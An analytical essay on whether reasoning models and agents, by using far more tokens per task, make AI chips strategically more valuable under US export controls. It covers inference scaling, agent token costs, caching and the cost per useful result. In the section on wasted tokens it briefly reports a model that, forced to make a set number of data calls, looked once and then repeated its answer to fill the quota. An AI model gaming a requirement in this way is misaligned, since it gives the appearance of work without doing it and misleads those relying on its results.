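# Do reasoning models and AI agents restore the strategic value of AI chips?

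## What is the argument, and why did it arise?

AI chips are processors built to carry out many simple calculations in parallel. Developers need them both to build modern AI systems and to run them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China, expecting that a country short of chips will fall behind in AI. The cost of reaching any given level of AI performance then kept falling, which seemed to make a chip shortage matter less. But from late 2024, developers released models that do far more computing for each question they answer, and many analysts concluded that chips now matter more than before. Measurement can settle much of this dispute, but only once it is clear which quantity each side means.

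### Training, inference and tokens

Developers use chips for training and inference. In training, they run data through a model and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until its output improves. The finished weights are just a file. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, and inference compute is the computing power this takes. A developer trains a given model more or less once but runs inference for every request. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek what the headlines miss*, put deployment (mostly inference for users and products) at 60 to 80 percent of the computing power that AI companies typically used, even before reasoning models had spread.

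Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and companies bill by the million tokens. A model repeats its calculation for each token it writes, using all the text so far (its context), so a long answer takes more computing than a short one.

A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. An agent works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine and reading the results. Both process many tokens that the user never sees.

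### The controls and the older worry

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first chip rules on 7 October 2022. Its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), said that China uses such chips to develop advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. A year later, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced tighter limits and named facial-recognition surveillance as a particular concern. The bureau said that under the first rules China could still buy chips that trained models almost as well as the best ones, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Policy has since both loosened and tightened. In December 2025, President Trump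 decided to license sales of certain advanced chips, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The uses that worried the bureau differ a lot in how much computing they need. A weapons engineer asking a model questions needs little, while surveillance of a whole population needs far more because it has to run constantly.

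Well before reasoning models, analysts had noticed a weakness in chip export controls. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. Some of that decline comes from better chips, which controls can withhold, but most comes from better algorithms, which are available to anyone who can read the published methods. Algorithmic efficiency was doubling every eight to nine months, enough on its own to cut the cost roughly 130-fold in five years. CNAS expected that by 2027 a developer confined to older, export-compliant chips would pay around ten times as much for training, if the controls worked perfectly. That developer would still match the best models only two to three years after they appeared, provided that the algorithms kept circulating.

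The chip time needed to run a model at a fixed capability, such as a given score on a test, also falls over time. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the turn of 2025, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, gave the example of a task that once took 500 hours of chip time and might now take 100. He concluded that it is hard to build a security policy around any specific capability when every capability gets easier to reach. If a government fears a fixed capability, chip controls can delay others from reaching it but eventually stop working.

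There is another half to this, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set it out formally. Let *i* be the money that an actor spends on computing for training and *p* the performance of the resulting model, with

*p = f(i)*

where the function *f* rises over time as chips and algorithms improve. Hold *p* fixed, and the money needed to reach it shrinks every year. They call this the access effect. Hold *i* fixed instead, and the performance it buys grows every year, which is the performance effect. One and the same discovery does both. A small developer gets last year's best model cheaply, and a large developer uses the trick to build something better still, so whoever spends most on computing keeps reaching new capabilities first. The exception is a task with a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent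 accuracy in the early 2000s, and a bigger budget has bought next to nothing there since.

Even in 2023, the older worry was only half of the theory. It was decisive for fixed capabilities but much weaker for frontier capability, the best performance available at a given date. Nobody had yet shown on a large scale that spending more on *running* a finished language model could also advance the frontier.

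### o1 and R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) reported that the company's model o1 did better the longer it worked on a problem before answering. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. On the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems. The new model solved 74 percent with one attempt at each, 83 percent by majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93 percent when a scoring program picked from 1,000 attempts.

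*Scaling inference* points out that accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing used, so each equal gain required multiplying the computing by the same factor. By OpenAI's own figures, one attempt at each of the exam's 15 problems solves 11.1 of them on average. A thousand attempts at each, or 15,000 in all, solves 13.9. The extra 2.8 problems took more than 5,000 additional attempts each.

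Some answers may be worth more than they cost to compute. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in *o1* (2024), said that o1 worked for seconds but that the company wanted later versions to work for hours, days or weeks. He asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek (2025) described it as on par with o1 in mathematics, code and reasoning, and Epoch AI agreed in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* that the two were comparable on benchmarks. R1 was an open-weight model, so anyone could download the weights and run it. DeepSeek also published six smaller models made by distillation, the training of a cheaper model on the outputs of a more capable or slower one.

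DeepSeek-AI's technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains evidence for both of the readings that followed. The team started from DeepSeek's existing V3 model and rewarded it for correct final answers, without showing it how to reason. During training, its single-attempt AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its answers grew steadily longer. When the team doubled the maximum answer length late in training, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, length and score both jumped. Training also required a great deal of inference. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total, many of them long.

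Hardly any of this made the headlines, which focused on prices. DeepSeek charged \$2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged \$60 for o1, according to *Three takeaways from DeepSeek's big week*. DeepSeek had also put the cost of training V3 at under \$6 million, a figure covering only the final training run. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell 17 percent.

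Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) appeared two days later and stated the efficiency reading most plainly. It argued that scarcity fosters innovation because engineers who are short of chips learn to manage with fewer, and that once China makes good chips of its own, it will have both the chips and the better algorithms. The controls might therefore be speeding up the progress they were meant to slow. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* likewise took R1 as a sign of how fast China could innovate around American hardware restrictions.

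By then, Heim and others on ChinaTalk had already argued the reverse, based on o1 and its announced successor o3. Heim said that if a model takes ten seconds to reply instead of one, it occupies the chips for ten times as long, and nobody else can use them meanwhile. Jordan Schneider, the host, concluded that this "makes the case for export controls even stronger", and Heim agreed. He added that a developer with ten times the computing power of a competitor has in effect ten times as many AI agents working for it. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, pointed out that renting AI chips was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States, which fits badly with this argument. Either China was not short of chips or it had little demand for them, and in both cases the controls were not yet constraining it much.

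After R1, Ashley Lin and Heim restated the case in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They wrote that performance now improved with computing at deployment as well as in training, so American companies with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips could adopt DeepSeek's techniques and get more out of them. They thought DeepSeek's efficiency was unremarkable, because algorithms had halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months for twelve years, a 262,000-fold reduction. R1's price was about 4 percent of o1's, but they warned that DeepSeek's profit margins might be thin. Companies set their own prices per token, and the computing used can be much more or less than the price suggests.

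RAND also answered the claim that controls backfire, arguing that if having fewer chips produced better innovation, small start-ups would lead the field, and they do not. This is a good argument that chips help overall, but it doesn't quite answer the Brookings point that scarcity makes engineers get more out of each chip. A developer can do that and still be behind. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described something like that position. Heim and Huang quote him as saying that his company needed four times the computing power to get comparable results, and that its problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips".

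These commentaries mostly argue about different things. Brookings wrote about the cost of training a good model, while the ChinaTalk and RAND pieces focused on the cost of running one many times and at length. Ball (2025) came closest to making this distinction in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*. He argued that the controls were never likely to stop one Chinese company from reaching one benchmark score. He thought it better to see them as an attempt to deny China a whole computing ecosystem, since the gains in productivity and military strength come from serving a model to millions or billions of people.

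The debate has continued in much the same terms. CNAS (2025) argued in July that efficient models such as R1 had not made computing power unimportant. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that the view of American chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated, partly because smuggling is reportedly widespread.

### One identity, three claims

A simple identity shows where the two readings part:

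total inference compute = number of tasks × tokens per task × compute per token

The identity is true by definition and doesn't explain causes. The efficiency reading relies on the last term, which falls as developers find ways to get the same quality from smaller or better-designed models. Better chips don't appear in the identity because they lower the price of a unit of computing, not the number of units used. The reading that chips matter more relies on the middle term, because reasoning models and agents use more tokens per task. A second version of that reading relies on the first term, because people find more uses for AI when it gets cheaper.

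The compute needed for a task depends on both the number of tokens it uses and the compute needed per token. Suppose compute per token falls to a fifth while tokens per task rise tenfold. Each task then needs twice as much compute. An actor who can buy more chips will buy them, while an actor with a fixed stock can do only half as many tasks, though probably better ones. If tokens per task had only tripled, the actor with the fixed stock could do two thirds more tasks than before.

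The terms also affect each other. Developers let models write at length partly because tokens have become cheap, and users bring more tasks for the same reason. So multiplying today's number of tasks by tomorrow's tokens per task does not give a reliable forecast.

The argument that chips have regained their strategic value contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence. One is that the cost per useful result isn't falling as fast as the price of a token, and at the frontier may be rising. This cost is the total spent on attempts, failures and checking, divided by the number of results good enough to use. Checking is included because extra attempts help only if something can pick out the good ones. OpenAI's o1 page reports that a version of o1 trained further for programming scored 213 points at an international programming olympiad with 50 submissions allowed per problem, and 362,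 above the gold-medal line, with 10,000. The official grader checked the submissions for free, but few customers have such a grader.

Another claim is that cheaper AI leads to so much more use that computing power for inference stays scarce. Economists call this the Jevons effect, a rise in the total use of a resource because people use it more efficiently. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) argued by analogy that if Henry Ford had found a way to make his cars go ten times as far on the same petrol, oil reserves would have become more valuable. They might have, but each mile would then need a tenth of the petrol, so total consumption would rise only if people drove more than ten times as far. This means the price elasticity of demand (the percentage rise in quantity demanded when the price falls by one percent) has to be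 greater than one. The analogy assumes that this is true of AI, which is an empirical question. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* was more careful about the related question of electricity demand. It expected efficiency to drive growth there too, but on a timeline that depends on how fast people take up AI services.

The last, strategic claim is that a shortage of chips limits what a rival can do. This requires chips to be the binding constraint, meaning that more money, talent or electricity would not help. The rival's access to a good model then matters less than its ability to run it. For this reason, GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* predicts that rapid growth in inference at deployment would make open weights somewhat less important.

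None of the three guarantees the next. A frontier result may be very expensive while total demand barely rises, because most work doesn't need one and customers won't pay for it. Total demand may rise until chips are sold out everywhere, while a rival government still has plenty for the few uses it cares about most. Heim and Huang made this distinction within days of R1's release, although they favour the controls. They argued that limits on computing could seriously obstruct uses that need large-scale deployment, such as mass surveillance, but have less effect on an application with a single user. Conversely, a country that can't buy, make or rent enough chips would be short of them even if chips were plentiful and results cheap in most of the world.

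## Why do reasoning models and agents use so many more tokens per task?

A model can use more tokens on a task in three ways. It can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. It can make many separate attempts, from which a vote or a checking program picks one. Or it can work as an agent, over many turns. People often combine these methods, for example by having ten agents work on one problem, each reasoning at length before every step. The methods help with different kinds of task, though. An agent reads far more tokens than it writes.

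### Longer reasoning

For each token, a language model runs through a fixed number of layers of calculation, one after another. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as people do in long division. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) therefore treats layers and tokens as partly interchangeable, so a model with more layers should need fewer tokens for the same chain of steps.

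Writing out steps helps when each step depends on the one before, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, looked for this difference in 151 test results from seven benchmarks. They divided the percentage points of accuracy that reasoning added by the factor by which it multiplied the number of tokens written. By this measure, reasoning was most efficient on the AIME mathematics exam, and it also did well on programming problems and on following complicated instructions. It did poorly on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of expert knowledge, even though that test is hard. Similarly, on *GIM* (2026), a test that mixes several kinds of thinking, going from medium to high effort improved models' logical reasoning about twice as much as their performance on world knowledge.

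The gains shrink as the chain of thought gets longer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measured this on 60 AIME problems with two fairly small, now dated models. For the model derived from DeepSeek's R1, each extra 500 tokens added 3.2 points of accuracy up to a limit of 2,000 tokens, 1.8 points between 2,000 and 4,000, and 0.9 points between 4,000 and 8,000.

Many newer models have an adjustable effort setting, and the highest levels add little. The table lists steps between effort levels in Wani and colleagues' study, and the last column shows the growth in written tokens that their scores imply.

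| Model | Test | Change in effort | Accuracy, points | Tokens multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | high to extra high | +0.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | high to extra high | +1.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro | medium to extra high | +1.5 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 | medium to extra high | +2.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | medium to extra high | −0.5 | 3.3 |
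| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond | high to maximum | −1.7 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | high to maximum | +2.4 | 1.6 |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.3 points is less than one problem. In two cases accuracy fell, perhaps because a model that already had the right answer went on to consider wrong ones. Increasing effort helps much more at lower levels. On *GIM*, going from low to high effort improved Claude 4.6 Opus's score by about as much as the gap between two different frontier models, while GPT 5.4 Pro gained almost nothing from going from high to extra high.

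Reasoning also accounts for nearly all of the cost of such tests. Wani and colleagues put its median share at 94.7 percent of the total for the question, the reasoning and the answer. The share is so high partly because these tests ask for very short answers. An AIME answer is a single whole number, so almost everything the model writes before it counts as reasoning. The share would be lower for a model drafting a contract or a long program.

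### Many attempts with selection

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that succeeds one time in 20 has a 64 percent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, and a more than 99 percent chance in 100. Researchers use the term "coverage" for the share of problems a model solves at least once. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Brown and colleagues that coverage in mathematics, code and formal proofs grows roughly as a power law in the number of attempts.

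When a model makes many attempts at a problem, the right answer still has to be identified among the wrong ones. One method is voting, which picks the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 5 percent of its attempts, one particular wrong answer in 10 percent, and every other answer less often. Extra attempts then only make that wrong answer more certain to win. Voting can therefore solve only the problems on which the model's most common answer is correct, a limit that *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls the modal ceiling.

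A checking program can do better, if it is reliable. Suppose that it passes every right answer but also a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. Of the answers that pass, the expected share that is right is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* and *f* both at 5 percent, this is 51 percent. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so making more won't raise that figure. Unit tests, small programs that check whether code works as it should, have this weakness. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* cites 2024 research showing that wrong programs that pass the tests limit accuracy, and that the best number of attempts is often small.

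Mass sampling therefore suits only a few kinds of task, such as proofs that a computer can check or code with very thorough tests, as in the programming olympiad problems o1 attempted. Elsewhere, coverage is a poor guide to the answers a customer would get.

### Agent loops

An agent can check some of its work by running the program it has just written, reading the error message and trying again. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how agents' performance changes with the number of tokens they may use. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that extra computing helped most where agents could verify their own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack on a computer system. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. On one set of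 AISI's own hacking tasks, agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after the institute raised the budget, and newer models gained more from the increase than older ones did.

The longest tasks show the steadiest gains from additional compute. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on attacking two simulated networks, one of which took 32 steps to compromise fully. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the compute used, as o1's had, and the institute saw no plateau.

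Other agents do reach a plateau. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) kept five models working until they used up a set budget. Most improved at first and then levelled off or got worse, partly because the growing record of their own work interfered with answers they had already got right. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) gave agents the job of improving other AI models. On a test of school mathematics, about 90 percent of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens or so added 2.1 points. On AIME, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agents kept refining their initial strategy when the task required a different one.

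*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also found large gains that varied sharply between benchmarks. On pass/fail tasks, it counted a run as successful if any submission was correct, and in some runs the agent learned its score after each submission. Its curves are therefore closer to coverage than to the results someone would get without a grader.

These results are compatible if newer models can use more tokens before their performance levels off. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, found that performance levels off in every period of model releases, but at a higher number of tokens in each successive period. More inference can also make up for less training, but cutting training compute by a factor of 10 takes about 25 times as much inference compute. Larger models got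 more out of each token on long, hard tasks, while smaller models got more on easy tasks.

### Why agents read far more than they write

A language model keeps no memory of its own between one request and the next. At every turn, the software around an agent therefore sends it the whole history again, including the instructions, the task, each tool call so far and each result. Suppose an agent starts with a context of *c* tokens and adds *d* tokens on each of *n* turns, counting both what it writes and what its tools return. It reads *c* tokens on the first turn, *c* + *d* on the second, and so on up to *c* + (*n* − 1)*d* on the last. The sum is

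*n·c* + *d·n*(*n* − 1)/2

With *c* = 10,000, *d* = 2,000 and *n* = 50, the agent reads 2.95 million tokens. If a quarter of the added tokens are its own, it writes 25,000, so it reads 118 tokens for each one it writes.

The second part of the formula grows with the square of the number of turns. If the same agent needs 100 turns instead of 50, it reads 10.9 million tokens, almost four times as many. Cutting the starting context from 10,000 tokens to 5,000 saves only 250,000 tokens over 50 turns.

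Companies can avoid most of the repeated work by caching. A model computes intermediate results for every token it processes. The provider stores these results, and if the next request begins with exactly the same text, the model reuses them and computes only what is new. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a cached token at roughly a tenth of the normal input price.

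In the example above, only 108,000 of the 2.95 million input tokens are new, and the agent is re-reading the rest. For GPT-5, OpenAI charged \$1.25 per million input tokens, \$0.125 per million if they were cached, and \$10 per million output tokens. At those prices, the task would cost \$3.94 without caching and \$0.74 with it, ignoring any charge for storing the text. Re-reading is still the largest part of the \$0.74, at \$0.36, compared with \$0.25 for output and \$0.13 for new input.

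The 81 percent saving in this example is close to the largest that Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured in *Don't Break the Cache*. They ran four models with and without caching, in more than 500 sessions in which agents searched the web to answer research questions. The best caching arrangement for each model cut the bill by about 80 percent for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46 percent for GPT-4o and 41 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the saving came from caching one long block of instructions that stayed the same throughout.

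Caching lowers the price of re-reading, but the number of tokens read still grows with the square of the number of turns. Caching doesn't reduce the number or price of the tokens an agent writes. Computing each new token still involves the entire context, and the stored results take up data-centre memory for as long as the provider keeps them.

### What agents use in practice

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults from real software projects. Each model tried to repair each fault four times. On average, the agents used 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single question about code, and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code with several rounds. These ratios compare different jobs, because someone using a chatbot to help with such a fault would still have to find the right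 files, make the change and test it themselves. The ratios also count re-read tokens in full, although re-reading a token costs about a tenth as much as reading it the first time, so the difference in cost is smaller than the difference in tokens.

The number of tokens a task will take is hard to predict. For the same model and the same fault, the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to estimate their own use in advance, the estimates correlated only weakly with actual use (0.39 at best) and were usually too low. Human experts' ratings of difficulty also predicted token use poorly. This seems to conflict with AISI's finding, reported by The Decoder, that the tokens agents need rise with the time a human expert needs, following a power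 law. A likely reason is that AISI's 289 tasks cover a much wider range of lengths, while most of the faults in SWE-bench would take a programmer between a few minutes and a few hours to fix.

Runs that used more tokens were hardly more accurate. Accuracy rose a little from the run with the fewest tokens to the next of the four, then levelled off. In the runs that used more tokens, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. These results don't show that a larger budget is unhelpful, because the agents decided when to stop. An agent that makes a mistake works for longer, so the runs with the most tokens include many that had already gone badly. Experiments that set the budget in advance, like AISI's, are better evidence of the effect of extra tokens.

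*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal 2026) tests how the task description and the level of effort affect the cost of running one Chinese model, Kimi K3. The study used five tasks involving the same kind of software fault, with twelve descriptions of each and three levels of effort, and repeated each combination 15 times, for 2,700 runs in all. Cutting a full description down to a short statement of what the user wants raised the cost by 29.7 percent on average. That estimate is rough (its 90 percent interval runs from 5 to 59 percent), and the rise on single tasks ranged from 13 to 115 percent. The level of effort mattered more, with the average cost rising from \$0.117 a run at low effort to \$0.561 at maximum. Kimi K3 solved four of the five tasks at least 98 percent of the time, so extra effort could do little to improve results on these tasks.

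One of the twelve descriptions contained the finished repair and told the agent just to apply it. Runs with that description cost 5 to 19 percent as much as runs with the full description. So most of an agent's tokens go into finding out what to change and checking that it works.

The bill also depends heavily on prices. In Smékal's results, output was 2.7 percent of the tokens but 51.1 percent of the cost. In Bai and colleagues' analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached reading was the largest cost, as in the worked example. A company using Kimi K3 would save more by reducing the number of turns, since each one involves writing, than by shortening the input.

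*Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest range of costs. The study covered seven models on 1,514 tasks that required answers from files, databases, documents and the web. A task cost \$8.46 on average with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about 150 times the \$0.055 average with GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model. Most of the gap comes from token prices, since Astra's are 167 times as high for input and 125 times as high for output. Astra also scored higher, at 70 percent against GLM's 15.

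Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69 percent at \$0.60 a task. Its prices are 40 percent of Astra's, so the rest of the cost gap, a factor of more than five, must come from Astra using more tokens. These costs are averages over five benchmarks, and Astra's varied widely among them. At list prices, its token counts on four of the benchmarks come to less than \$3 a task, so the fifth must have cost something like \$28 a task. That benchmark's 380 tasks require the agent to follow clues between a database and the web. It is also where Astra did better than Opus, by 69 percent to 61. Whether those eight points justify the extra cost depends on the value of a correct answer.

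### How much of this is waste?

One objection is that many of these tokens are wasted and better design will eliminate them. If so, high token use today is weak evidence of how many chips people will need in a few years.

Agents waste many tokens. In the models that used the most tokens in Bai and colleagues' study, about half of all file operations repeated an earlier one on the same file. Agents also keep trying when they can't succeed. They used more tokens on the 100 faults that no model could repair than on the 230 that every model could, and in the worst case the difference was about 2 million tokens per fault. The software around the models adds to the waste. Zhang and colleagues found 120 mistakes in the way ten popular agent programs used caching, and 108 of them caused no error message. One program put the exact time at the start of its instructions, so no two requests began with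 the same text and the cache never worked. Another rebuilt its instructions on every turn, which raised its costs by about 75 percent. These mistakes are easy to correct, and developers had corrected all 120.

A model can also use more tokens without doing more work on a problem. Sourati and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.5 often answered questions without opening the data. They forced it to make as many calls as a team of agents directed by a planner had made on the same questions. On one benchmark, its accuracy rose from 22 to 38 percent, while the team reached 73 percent. The lone model had looked at the data once and then repeated its answer until it had made the required number of calls.

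However, the obvious remedies have not lowered costs so far. Re-reading accounts for most of the tokens, so Sourati and colleagues replaced the long history with a short summary. This kept prompts to about three times their starting size, instead of fourteen, but the cost per task rose by between 20 and 80 percent. The agent had to write a new summary after every step, which is expensive, and the new text no longer matched the cache. Some agents also went back to fetch what the summary had left out. Giving agents a description of the data in advance cut the number of calls by 22 to 30 percent but also raised costs, because every prompt included the description. Other designs may do better. An agent that summarised only occasionally, for example, would avoid much of the extra writing.

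Some of the extra tokens are clearly worth paying for. In one of Sourati and colleagues' benchmarks, GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off got 37 percent of the questions right, and it answered 24 percent of them without looking at the data. At medium effort it got 72 percent right, while the cost per task rose from \$0.07 to between \$0.18 and \$0.21. High effort brought no further improvement.

The waste in these studies mostly amounts to a factor of between one and six. That range covers the caching mistake that raised costs by 75 percent, the vague task descriptions, the difference between Astra and Opus, and the use of maximum effort on tasks that a model can solve at low effort. Removing all of this waste would make agents several times cheaper, but they would still use far more tokens than a chatbot because they have to look through files, try things out and read the results over many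 turns. The useful token budget has also been growing with each generation of models, even as the number of tokens needed for a fixed score tends to fall. An operator who saves tokens on easy tasks can use them on longer ones that agents could not finish before.

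## Is a useful result getting cheaper or dearer?

Customers pay for tokens, but they want answers that are good enough to use. The cost of a useful result includes failed attempts and checking, so it can fall even when the number of tokens and the price per token rise.

### Failures and checks

Let *C* be the cost of one attempt, *p* the chance that it succeeds and *k* the cost of checking it. If attempts succeed or fail independently of each other, a customer needs 1/*p* of them on average to get one success, and has to check each one. So

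cost per useful result = *C*/*p* + *k*/*p*

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, measured *C*/*p* for ten models. Their formula has no term for checking.

Suppose an old model costs \$0.50 per attempt and succeeds 10 percent of the time. A new model succeeds 80 percent of the time. It uses 20 times as many tokens at a fifth of the price per token, so each attempt costs \$2. The table shows each model's cost per success at three prices per check.

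| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Free check | \$5.00 | \$2.50 |
| \$1 check | \$15.00 | \$3.75 |
| \$10 check | \$105.00 | \$15.00 |

If checking results costs nothing, a success costs half as much with the new model as with the old one, even though it takes 2.5 times as many tokens. The new model averages 1.25 long attempts per success, compared with ten short ones for the old model. Its successes would cost more than the old model's only if it used more than 40 times as many tokens per attempt.

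The more expensive it is to check a result, the greater the cost advantage of the model that fails less often. At \$10 a check, roughly the price of a few minutes of a professional's time, the new model is seven times cheaper per success, and the gap approaches eight times as checks get more expensive. But expensive checks also make the price of tokens less important. Checking accounts for \$12.50 of the new model's \$15 cost per success, so if tokens became another ten times cheaper, a success would still cost \$12.75.

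Who checks a result also matters for chips. If people check it, computing is a small part of its cost, but if another model does, the check uses inference compute too.

Errors in checking widen the gap. If a check passes 5 percent of wrong answers, the customer accepts 0.45 wrong answers for each right one with the old model and 0.0125 with the new one. If acting on a wrong answer costs \$100, these errors add \$45 to the cost of each useful result from the old model and \$1.25 to the cost of each one from the new model.

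Assuming that attempts are independent can also mislead. A model might score 50 percent because it solves every problem half the time, or because it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. In the second case, a customer with one of the unsolved problems won't get a solution however many attempts they pay for. Erol and colleagues therefore define the cost separately for each problem, and it is infinite if the model never succeeds.

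In the comparison of seven models by Sourati and colleagues, from the previous section, dividing each model's cost per task by its score gives \$0.37 per solved task for GLM-4.7-Flash, \$0.87 for Claude Opus 5.5 and \$12.09 for GPT-6 Astra. GLM fails 85 percent of the time, so it is the cheapest only while checking is almost free. Ten cents per check is enough to make Opus cheaper. Astra's average score is only one point higher than Opus's, so a check would have to cost hundreds of dollars before Astra became cheaper per solved task. GLM's \$0.37 is also useful only to someone who has a large pile of tasks and doesn't mind which of them get done.

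### When reasoning pays for itself

Erol and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, some of which reasoned at length. They added a human expert as an alternative, with an estimated fee for each problem. For every problem, they took the cost of the cheaper option, model or expert, then averaged these costs over the whole test.

On the AIME mathematics exam, the average cost per problem was \$14.01 with GPT-4o, \$2.85 with o1 and \$2.03 with the smaller o3-mini. GPT-4o's tokens were much cheaper than o1's, but most of the problems still went to the expert, whose fee made up most of the average cost. On the easier MATH 500 test, the average was \$0.21 with DeepSeek's R1 and \$0.96 with GPT-4o. But adding two-digit numbers cost about 400 times as much with o1 as with a small Llama model, which could already do it.

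So longer reasoning lowers the cost of a result when it turns many failures into successes, and raises it when a cheaper model would have succeeded anyway. The same study found that voting among a model's answers, or having the model revise them, rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the cost.

Between May 2024 and February 2025, the lowest cost of solving a hard mathematical problem halved every few months. Part of that fall came from models solving problems for the first time, which replaced an expert's fee of several dollars with a few cents of computing. The measure also can't rise, because old models remain an option and a new model can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. It works well for tracking the price of solving a fixed set of problems, but it can't detect a rise in the cost of the best available performance.

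### The same score for less money

The largest estimated price falls are for single tokens. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that reached a given score on six benchmarks, with data up to early 2025, and found that it fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. On its release in March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and cost \$37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024 Microsoft's small Phi 4 model scored 53 percent for \$0.12. According to the fitted trend, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest declines all came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would continue.

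These figures overstate how much the cost of a result has fallen if newer models generate more tokens to reach the same score. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI acknowledged that its earlier data did not account for reasoning models. It added that developers may have tuned their models to the tests or trained them on the questions.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, priced complete test runs instead. For each model, they multiplied the tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest prices on offer at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the equation

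log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · *t* + ε

where *t* is time, ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained, and logit(score) is the logarithm of score/(1 − score). The logit stretches the scale towards 100 percent, where each further point is harder to gain. β₁ captures how much more a better score costs at any one time, and β₂ how the cost of a given score changes. With *t* in years and natural logarithms, a given score gets cheaper by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. A run's cost includes the questions that the model got wrong, so at a fixed score the cost per correct answer falls at the same rate.

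| Test | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

The study's headline figure, a price fall of 5 to 10 times a year, covers only the best-value models, meaning those that no earlier model beat on both score and price. Singling them out makes sense because a customer who watches costs would choose among them, but leaving out new models that were poor value also makes the fall steeper. For all open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, prices fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and the interval includes no fall at all.

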